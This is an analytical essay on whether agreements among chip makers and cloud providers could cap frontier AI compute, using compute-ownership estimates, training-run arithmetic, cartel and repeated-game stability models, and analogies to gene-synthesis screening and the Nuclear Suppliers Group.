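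Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute at 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for xAI. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can only estimate how Google divides its chips. The five add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million.

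Based on these figures, the outsiders' share s in the leakage formula for a cap on developers is about 0.5 to 0.6 if all five labs sign, and 0.7 to 0.8 if only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do. With e = 1 and σ = 0.5, the leakage rate is 50% to 62% across these cases. Better chip counts would therefore change the leakage estimate much less than better knowledge of how suppliers respond to falling prices.

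### Who owns the chips

Who owns the chips matters for a supply agreement, and ownership is concentrated. Five US "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. xAI had about 3%, which leaves roughly a fifth for CoreWeave, the smaller neoclouds and everyone else. That fifth includes state-backed buyers outside China, but their share is unknown because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a large group of owners under "Other".

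The following table shows what three possible memberships would cover, as shares of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

| Signatories | Share covered | Range | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta and SpaceX | 40% | 37–41% | 12 million H100e |
| The five hyperscalers | 71% | 70–72% | 5.8 million H100e |
| Every owner outside China | 91% | 85–94% | 1.8 million H100e |

The first row assumes that the three large chip owners that signed the White House Accord add a supply clause to it. Nvidia also signed, but it could only withhold new chips. The ranges in the first two rows reflect only uncertainty about the number of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI also has to infer how Nvidia's sales divide among buyers, so the true ranges are wider.

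The third row shows roughly the broadest voluntary agreement possible. It is based on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips provide about 900,000 of that, legal imports 460,000, smuggled chips 450,000, and data centres abroad just over a million. The agreement would cut off the compute rented abroad, leaving 1.8 million. The range comes from adding all of ChinaTalk's low figures and then all of its high ones, which exaggerates the spread.

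Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e were about 6% of the compute sold, so an agreement would have to cover more than 94% before refusing to supply Anthropic was certain to leave it short. Only the third row comes close. If just the hyperscalers signed, 5.8 million H100e would remain outside the agreement, almost five times what Anthropic used. But Chinese companies and xAI own about 1.6 million of that, and most of the rest already has users, so Anthropic would depend on some of it being reallocated.

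King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, used a different method to estimate how much compute might be for rent. King started with the 20 million H100e and subtracted sales to China, the chips of companies with no cloud business and the chips that US frontier labs use, which left about 9 million commercially available. King wanted to find the most that Chinese companies could be renting, but the figure is also a rough ceiling on what an excluded developer could rent before any provider signs. Hyperscalers own much of this capacity, so the ceiling would fall considerably if they signed.

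### Chinese-made chips

An agreement among today's leading chip makers and clouds could not stop Chinese companies from making their own chips. The largest Chinese designer is Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia should ship in the same year. (Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is thus larger than all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, so the amounts in the table are already well out of date, even if the shares are not.)

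Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Half of its 2026 chips avoid the shortage by using slower memory. Another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch AI assumes that this stock runs out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's processors are also weak. The newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

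Even so, 880,000 H100e is about three quarters of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. An excluded American developer would probably get very little of it, because Chinese developers are short of compute themselves, according to Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. Domestic chips are a real alternative for a Chinese developer. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, though this is only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Tech Buzz China investigated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

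### From chips to training runs

The compute in a training run is the number of chips times their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve (utilisation), and the time in seconds. SpaceX's 50,000 H200s are a convenient example. Each can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, 90 days of training deliver:

50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ **1.5 × 10^26 FLOP**

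Ninety days are 2,160 hours, so at $5 per GPU-hour the run costs about $540 million.

| Run or threshold | FLOP | Time on 50,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for models with systemic risk | 10^25 | 6 days |
| Threshold in the California and New York laws | 10^26 | 59 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative estimate) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 88 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 293 days |
| Newest frontier runs (informal estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 761 days |

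Kumar and Manning (2025) describe the European threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, along with a US export framework from 2025 that also used 10^26 FLOP. The figures for Opus 4 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, which in mid-2026 listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The last row is less certain because the estimates behind it were made without access to Anthropic's records. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, attributes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to a run that was "probably" Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A discussion on the same forum, *My picture of the present in AI*, reaches a similar number by multiplying plausible chip counts by time and 40% utilisation.

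The forum discussion also suggests that frontier developers now mostly train with 8-bit arithmetic, which H200s perform twice as fast. Using it would halve every training time in the table. Even then, the cluster would need more than a year to match the newest runs. To match them in 90 days, a developer would need about 420,000 H200s for $4.6 billion, or half as many with 8-bit arithmetic. The cluster would pass the legal thresholds quickly, but these no longer mark the frontier. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

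Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a much stricter limit, a budget of 10^21 FLOP per month. The 50,000 H200s would use that up in 51 seconds, so even a tiny leak of compute would be a large violation of such a limit.

### What one cluster adds to a research programme

Developers spend much of their compute before the final training run. They test ideas on smaller models, drop most of the ideas, and try to confirm that the rest will work at full size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an interview in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a long and expensive run. In 2024, OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably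 won't)* puts OpenAI's research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. At the 2025 rate, OpenAI would spend $540 million in about three weeks.

The value of leaked compute therefore depends on what the buyer already has. A developer that has finished its experiments and lacks only the chips for the final run could train a whole model during one 90-day lease. A newcomer would have to spend much of the lease working out what to train.

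The same cluster would help a company more under a limit on research than under a cap on training runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving only 5% for making models more capable. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, 5% was about 60,000 H100e, so secretly renting 50,000 H200s would have nearly doubled its capabilities research. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If its compute has grown about as fast, the secret cluster would now add only about a fifth.

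An excluded developer might also combine several smaller clusters. Methods such as DiLoCo make slow connections less of an obstacle by letting each site train its own copy of the model and share its changes occasionally. Barnett singles out these methods for further study because they could undermine limits that assume large runs need one large site. Distance is a problem between clusters that share a run, but not between a developer and a single cluster it rents. ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese developers can use rented foreign compute for large-scale training, which it bases on connection delays, therefore does not apply to a run on one cluster.

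### How much compute new methods need

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate Barnett cites. If a compute limit also slowed the discovery of better algorithms, the models that leaked chips could train would improve more slowly.

To find out whether it would, Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the combined speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. SpaceX's 50,000 H200s could do that in two seconds. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations,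 mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only short tests. Some of these still required many chips. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's memory across GPUs, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

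The estimates cover only pretraining and only open models. They leave out failed experiments, which could be most of the work, and often the later tests that showed an innovation still worked in large models. But researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute, so a cap might have blocked fewer innovations than the count suggests. The trend is more encouraging for advocates of limits, because the FLOP required grew about 2.5 times a year among innovations that used more than negligible compute. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical innovation would need around 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A leaked cluster of 50,000 chips could still support fifty such projects at once.

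Barnett's data also come from a time when people did the research, whereas AI agents now do a growing share of it and need compute to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. A limit on compute could therefore slow research more than the older papers suggest.

An innovation that takes little compute to discover may still need a lot of compute to be useful. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes that help large models far more than small ones: the move to transformers from an older type of network, and a better balance between model size and training data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that help at any scale and found that together they could match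 the effect of up to 3.5 times as much compute. Both results suggest that a developer with only a few chips gets a modest benefit from new algorithms. They offer little reassurance about a 50,000-chip cluster, because its 90-day run would be over 700 times larger than the 2 × 10^23 FLOP runs for which *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* calculated its gains.

### What followers get from leaders

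A developer that is behind can learn from those ahead, which takes fewer resources than discovering everything itself. It can train its model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), adopt algorithms that the leaders publish, or steal their methods or model weights.

AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. After a halt, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and fewer new methods to copy.

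The lag of four to eight months agrees fairly well with other measurements. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four months. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October. But these lags were all measured while the leaders were still advancing. Nobody has observed what happens when the leaders stop, so the one-year figure is a judgement. AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. China may depend on American methods less than the project assumes, since DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. Barnett cautions that developers tend to cite their own work, so the true share may be lower.

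An American developer outside the agreement would probably catch up faster than a Chinese one, because it could rent better chips and hire people from the leading companies. It could also distil any model the leaders still offered to the public. A pause in training does not prevent this, and leaders who move chips from research to serving customers may make their existing models easier to use. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models limits distillation more, because a follower cannot easily query a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

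### How fast a small leak grows

Having 50,000 H200s outside the agreement looks tolerable if the limit lasts only a few months. In 90 days, they would provide about an eighth of the compute for a frontier training run, or a quarter with 8-bit arithmetic, and very little of the compute for a research programme. A developer that depends on other developers' methods would also struggle to overtake them with these chips.

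Over a longer period, the importance of leaked compute depends largely on whether frontier training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a fixed amount of leaked compute would soon be trivial by comparison. A successful cap stops this growth, so the compute an excluded developer needs to match the frontier stops rising.

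Suppose the cap holds frontier runs at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 8.5 times the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP that an excluded developer's leaked cluster can deliver in 90 days. If the developer got no more chips but its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would match the capped models in about two years. If its compute also grew 2.5-fold each year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown, it would need about 13 months. With the same growth in compute but no better algorithms, it would need about 28 months.

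These rough calculations assume that the developer can pay for a cluster that grows this quickly and already knows how to use it. The rate of algorithmic progress is estimated from years when the leaders were racing and publishing at least some of their methods, so progress would probably be slower under a limit that also slowed their research. A limit on training runs alone would leave the leaders free to keep improving their algorithms, and some of those improvements would reach the excluded developer.

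The share of compute outside the agreement could also shrink on its own. The hyperscalers' share has been rising, and in an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years. But a cap on developers would stop that growth and leave the new chips to others. A supply agreement among the hyperscalers would do more to limit the outside share, provided they kept their own. Even then, if the world's compute grew 2.5 times a year, the 29% outside would grow from 5.8 million H100e to about 36 million in two years.

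## Why suppliers join, stay out or break an agreement

A cloud company that signs a supply agreement gives up sales to excluded buyers. A company that stays out can serve those buyers, and it benefits as much as any signatory if the agreement makes AI safer. Each provider would therefore prefer the others to sign. It may still join if the agreement would fail without it, if customers or governments reward signatories, or if it owns part of a developer that gains when a rival runs short of chips.

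Signing costs a supplier little when compute is scarce. If other customers are waiting, a signatory can turn a developer away and rent the same chips to someone else, losing only the premium that the developer would have paid. If its data centres are half empty, it loses the whole rent. A shortage doesn't make the agreement effective, however, because customers who move to the signatory can still free capacity at non-signatories for the developer to rent.

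### When a group of signatories is stable

Cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to limit their sales or fix a price, have a similar problem with outsiders. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) calls a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Both tests account for how the move itself would affect the price.

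In their model, some of an industry's identical firms form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Cartel members hold back output to keep the price up and outsiders don't, so outsiders always earn more. The paper includes an example in which the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. For an industry of ten, the example's equations give these profits:

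| Firms in the cartel | Member's profit, compared with full competition | Outsider's profit, compared with full competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| 3 | +2.3% | +4.7% |
| 4 | +4.2% | +8.5% |
| 9 | +25% | +57% |
| 10 | +33% | no outsiders |

A member of the three-firm cartel earns less than an outsider but stays. If it left, the cartel would shrink to two, the price would drop, and its gain would fall from 2.3% to 2.0%. No outsider wants to become the fourth member, because its gain would fall from 4.7% to 4.2%. All ten firms would do much better in a cartel of ten, but any one of them could then leave and raise its gain from 33% to 57%. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger likewise gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

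Members of a supply agreement would not be holding back output to raise the price. In return for their lost sales they get more safety, and outsiders get it too. Suppose B(k) is what the safety from k signatures is worth to one provider, and c is the cost of signing, less any commercial rewards. If all providers are alike, the two conditions become:

- no signatory leaves if B(k) − B(k − 1) ≥ c;
- no outsider joins if B(k + 1) − B(k) ≤ c.

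Stability therefore depends on how much safety one more signature adds. When reshuffling is easy, most signatures add none. Suppose there are twenty clouds with 5 units of compute each, and an excluded developer needs 5 units. After nineteen clouds have signed, the developer can still get everything it needs from the twentieth, once that cloud's tenants have moved. Only the last signature has any effect. Two outcomes are then stable. Either nobody signs, or all twenty do and each knows that the agreement would collapse if it left. With any number in between, the signatories bear the burden of signing without adding any safety, so they have reason to leave. In practice, moving costs and the scarcity of large clusters would give earlier signatures some value.

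Real providers also differ greatly in size. At the end of 2025, Google had a quarter of the world's AI compute, about four times what Anthropic used. An agreement to refuse compute to a developer of Anthropic's size could therefore easily fail if Google stayed out, and Google would have to weigh that when deciding whether to join. A neocloud with 0.1% of the world's compute can reasonably think its signature makes little difference.

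There are so few leading chip makers that each one's choice matters. If Nvidia signed and AMD did not, AMD could sell to every developer that Nvidia's customers had to turn away. It could not do so quickly, because both companies depend on TSMC, which is short of capacity. AMD would first have to take chips from its existing customers, who might then go to Nvidia. Over several years, AMD could order more chips from TSMC, which would make staying out more attractive.

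Governments that negotiate over pollution face a similar choice, since every country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it signs. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains that in a standard simple model at most three countries join a climate agreement. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. These models treat countries as identical and leave out side payments, so they don't predict how many compute suppliers would join an agreement. But they support the worry that a stable agreement may include too few suppliers to be useful.

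A less demanding agreement can attract more members. Harstad contrasts "deep but narrow" agreements with "broad but shallow" ones and shows that the shallow ones sometimes achieve more in total. Under a shallow compute agreement, suppliers might refuse to rent out only their largest clusters. More cloud providers could afford to sign it, but developers that already own a large cluster could get around it by renting smaller blocks.

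### Keeping the promise after signing

After signing an agreement, a provider can break it at any time. If it secretly sells to an excluded buyer, the other signatories will keep refusing that buyer until they find out. Harstad notes that compliance can therefore be harder to secure than participation.

A repeated game shows when a provider would comply. Suppose it earns a profit of 10 per period while it keeps the agreement and 14 while it secretly sells to excluded buyers. Once caught, it loses its favoured place in the queue for new chips and earns 6 in every later period. The discount factor δ (delta) is the value today of one unit of profit a period from now, so at δ = 0.9 a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 today.

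If detection is certain, cheating brings 14 once and 6 from then on. Complying pays when:

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A provider that values next period's profit at less than half of today's will cheat even though it knows it will be caught.

Now suppose the chance of detection in each period is only q. Cheating for one period brings an extra g = 14 − 10 = 4. With probability q, it also costs l = 10 − 6 = 4 in every later period, and those losses are worth l × δ/(1 − δ) today. Complying pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

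**q ≥ (g/l) × (1 − δ)/δ**

With δ = 0.9, the chance of detection must be at least 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. The table gives the minimum for less patient providers, and for a case where cheating brings twice as much or the penalty is half as large.

| Discount factor | Gain of 4, loss of 4 | Gain of 8 and loss of 4, or gain of 4 and loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 86% |
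| 0.6 | 67% | Cheating always pays |
| 0.5 | 100% | Cheating always pays |

The minimum detection rate is as low as 11% only if the penalty never ends. At that rate, a cheating provider would supply the excluded buyer for nine periods on average before anyone caught it. If the provider got its place in the queue back after two periods, the minimum would rise to 58%. The penalty also ends if the agreement does, so a one-in-five chance each period that the agreement ends would raise the minimum to 39%. A temporary limit, which is what most advocates of pacing want, is therefore harder to enforce in this way than a permanent one.

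A signatory also gains more from cheating when excluded buyers bid against one another or when it has idle chips. The loss from cheating is larger for a cloud provider that needs Nvidia's next generation of GPUs than for one that is willing to rent out old ones or that designs its own.

Studies of real cartels support parts of this picture. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. A cartel could therefore break up because one member was in financial trouble, even if credit was cheap for everyone else. The study also found that retaliating against suspected cheats made a cartel more likely to collapse. In the game, the threat of punishment is enough and is never carried out, but a real cartel that has to punish its members is often already failing,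 and the punishment may make things worse.

In their review *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) concluded that new competitors and changing economic conditions cause cartels more trouble than cheating does. The average cartel in the studies they covered lasted about five years, but many ended much sooner and others much later. For compute, the new competitors are neoclouds that did not exist when the signatories made their agreement, and conditions change with every generation of chips.

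### Nvidia's interest in selling

Nvidia has the most to lose if AI companies buy less compute. It reported that its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Its commitments to buy from its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia expects $203 billion of those commitments to fall due in its next financial year. If developers cut their orders, Nvidia would still have to pay for much of the memory.

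A lasting cap on developers would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Refusing to supply one developer would cost Nvidia little while other customers were waiting, because it could sell them the same chips. But the refused developer might adapt its software to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and Nvidia might not win it back.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has publicly opposed the case for slowing down. In September he called the leading developers' warnings irresponsible and said the developers "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He put the chance that the world would end by 2030 at zero. Three days later he called fears of an existential threat from AI a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). He has also suggested that alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks also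 serves as a sales pitch. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) notes how odd it is that the companies building frontier models are asking for restraint while their chip supplier argues against it.

Huang accepts some pauses. He says that a company should not release a product if it doubts the product is safe, and that a developer losing control of its AI should stop and fix the problem. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* reports his view that market forces already give companies a reason to do this, so no new law is necessary. Mark Zuckerberg has made the related argument that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. These arguments work for faults that customers notice and pay to avoid, but they are weaker for a disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

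Huang may be sincere, and developers who call for limits have commercial interests too. The stability conditions depend on his beliefs as much as on Nvidia's sales. If he thinks the danger is negligible, then B, the value of the extra safety, is close to zero for Nvidia, and only commercial or political rewards would persuade it to sign. Huang signed the White House Accord, which shows that Nvidia will join an agreement that doesn't restrict its sales.

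Sellers of Nvidia chips can also punish clouds by withholding supply. After a new US rule in November, sellers reportedly told neoclouds that they would get no GPUs if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes the report to CNBC. This makes the loss of chip supply in the game a realistic threat, although these sellers were responding to the law and had their own reasons to avoid trouble with the government.

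### Neoclouds and their debts

Neoclouds are the most likely to supply an excluded developer because renting out AI chips is nearly all they do. Many are also heavily in debt. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its net interest costs were $846 million, according to CoreWeave (2026). Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that the company has about $47 billion of debt and does not expect even an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028.

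With margins this thin, even a modest premium strongly tempts suppliers to sell to excluded buyers. If those buyers had paid CoreWeave 10% extra for a fifth of what it sold that quarter, its operating profit would have risen by about $73 million, or 35%, which is close to the 40% rise from 10 to 14 in the game.

Debt can also make a company less patient. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* cites an estimate from Credit Benchmark, a financial data firm, that a neocloud has a 4.8% chance of defaulting within a year. CoreWeave pays about 7% a year in interest on its debt. Together, these figures give an annual discount factor of about 0.89, and with the payoffs in the game, the chance of detection would have to be at least 13% a year. Kulp also cites a much more pessimistic forecast from the research firm Gartner, that 80% of neoclouds may fail or be acquired by the end of 2030. If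 that happens at a constant rate over four years, a neocloud has about a two-thirds chance of surviving each year as an independent company. Its discount factor then drops to about 0.62, and the minimum chance of detection rises to 60% a year.

This second calculation probably overstates the problem, because a neocloud's buyer also wants good relations with Nvidia and would pay less for a company that had lost them. But a manager who expects to miss next month's loan payment may discount the future even more steeply than in either calculation.

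High rental prices have so far reduced the temptation. Prices rose for most of 2026, and CoreWeave reported that rents for its older chips were up 30% to 50% on the previous quarter. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to keep some back. A neocloud in that position can refuse a developer without leaving chips idle. Asianet Newsable reports that every GPU model in an Andreessen Horowitz analysis rented for at least 9% more than steady depreciation over six years would imply.

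The market weakened in November. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19, though it was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Asian neoclouds were losing Chinese customers because of new US restrictions and were trying to rent the capacity to Americans instead. CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, another neocloud, each lost over a quarter of their stock-market value in a week, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off* reports. If rents kept falling while interest payments stayed the same, neoclouds would be eager to rent to an excluded developer with cash.

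Some neoclouds could hardly refuse their largest customers. Anthropic has committed tens of billions of dollars to each of Nscale and Lambda, and both are preparing to go public. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should cover most of the company's spending in 2027. A neocloud that relies on both a developer and Nvidia for money would be in serious difficulty if Nvidia asked it to cut the developer off.

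Nvidia would also have difficulty punishing neoclouds. The research firm GlobalData says that part of the neoclouds' growth depends on support from their suppliers, and warns that a fall in demand could hit chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders together (IT-Online, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, 2026). If Nvidia punished a neocloud whose revenue it had guaranteed, it might have to pay for the damage itself. Neoclouds that know this may not take the threat of punishment seriously.

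A neocloud's failure could also take chips out of an agreement without anyone breaking a promise. Mark McDonald of Gartner told Kulp that a failed neocloud's assets don't disappear, and that somebody may buy them or take control of the company. The chips are available to excluded buyers if the new owner has not signed, but the agreement's coverage grows if a signatory hyperscaler buys them.

### Clouds that own part of a developer

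The hyperscalers can be more patient because they earn money from many other products. Three of them also have a direct interest in which developers get compute. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, has rights to its technology until 2032 and receives a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns part of Anthropic and also builds Gemini. It recorded about $28.7 billion in unrealised AI-related gains in the same quarter.

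These stakes give a cloud provider a reason to refuse service to rivals of the developer it has invested in. If Microsoft turned away a competitor of OpenAI, it would lose all the profit on that contract and receive about 27% of OpenAI's gain. Microsoft would therefore profit from refusing if OpenAI gained more than 3.7 times what Microsoft lost. The calculation is simpler for Google, which would keep all of Gemini's gain.

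Ownership stakes also make a cloud provider reluctant to cut off a developer it partly owns. If Amazon refused to supply Anthropic, it would lose rental income and its Anthropic shares would fall in value. A supply agreement among hyperscalers might therefore be strict with newcomers and lenient with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the developers most likely to build a dangerous model. Competition authorities would also have good reason to ask whether safety was the real motive.

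Aicentral argues that these holdings align the companies' interests without any formal agreement. They do so only partly, because Microsoft gains when OpenAI wins customers from Anthropic, and Amazon gains when the opposite happens. Microsoft also rents compute to Anthropic. Shared ownership could help start an agreement, but the owners would probably disagree about the first important case.

### Concentration and commercial pressure

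Suppliers could plausibly reach and keep an agreement. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so a handful of executives could negotiate together, as six did at the White House. In the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, because each departure moves the price, but none exists when firms are so numerous that no single one has any influence. Large cloud providers can also see each other's data centres and often hear about each other's contracts, so a major violation would be hard to hide.

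The opposing view is that too much money depends on growth for suppliers to accept limits. Axios attributes about 40% of the US stock market to the AI boom and notes that a record third of American wealth is in shares. A supplier that accepted lower sales would have to explain the decision to its investors and, if it had debt, to its lenders.

Market concentration makes it easier for the largest companies to reach an agreement and keep it. It does much less to stop leakage, because the smaller companies outside the agreement face the heaviest commercial pressure. An agreement among hyperscalers could survive for years without withholding much compute from anyone. High profits would also attract new neoclouds that had not signed.

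The breach at Hugging Face led several chief executives to call for a slowdown within two months. A worse incident could make the danger more obvious, which might lead suppliers to value safety more too, and some customers and governments would probably prefer to deal with signatories. The history of two other industries gives some idea of what suppliers do after such a shock or when they expect one.

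### Screening by gene-synthesis companies

Customers send gene-synthesis companies a DNA sequence, and the companies make the molecule and ship it. Most customers are doing ordinary research, but some sequences come from dangerous viruses or toxins. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who their customers are. In most countries, no law required them to do this. The consortium says its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

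The agreement has lasted well over a decade, which is encouraging for voluntary supply limits, but signing it cost the companies little. Very few orders are suspicious, so a company that refuses them loses almost no revenue. Its main expense is paying experts to review the orders that the software flags. The companies also have a strong interest in preventing an attack with DNA they sold, so they would gain very little from cheating and could lose an enormous amount.

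A dangerous order of DNA is small enough for a non-member with a thousandth of the market to fill in full, so a risk remains even when members cover 80% of the market. Non-members can also charge less because they don't pay for screening. Customers can also avoid the consortium by printing DNA on machines in their own laboratories, much as a developer can avoid cloud companies by building its own data centre.

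Membership also doesn't guarantee that screening works. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had placed disguised orders for harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and that 36, including consortium members, shipped them. The companies could fairly reply that their customer was a genuine research organisation and that the sales were legal. But the test suggests that members were following their procedures without achieving the purpose of those procedures. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins until its makers updated it.

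Governments have tried to reward companies that screen. A 2024 US framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from such companies, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The same approach would suit compute quite well, because governments and large businesses rent a lot of it and could insist on signatory providers. That would lower c for any cloud provider that wanted their business.

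The comparison does not hold for the amounts involved. A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which a tiny non-member cannot supply, and this is a clear advantage for compute limits. But refusing one such developer can cost a cloud provider tens of billions of dollars. The consortium has never had to ask its members to give up anything like that much, so its survival is weak evidence of whether cloud providers would refuse a major customer. Its test results are more relevant, because a cloud provider can check a customer's name and still miss who is really using the chips.

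### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water it needed, both for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and published its first guidelines in 1978. It now has 48 members. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government carries them out through its own export laws.

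The small group of founders were Cold War rivals and competed for reactor sales, yet they agreed within a few years because a visible shock had shown each of them what its exports could be used for. Their agreement supports the view that a small number of large suppliers can cooperate when they see a common danger. The group tightened its rules again after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, this time to cover goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

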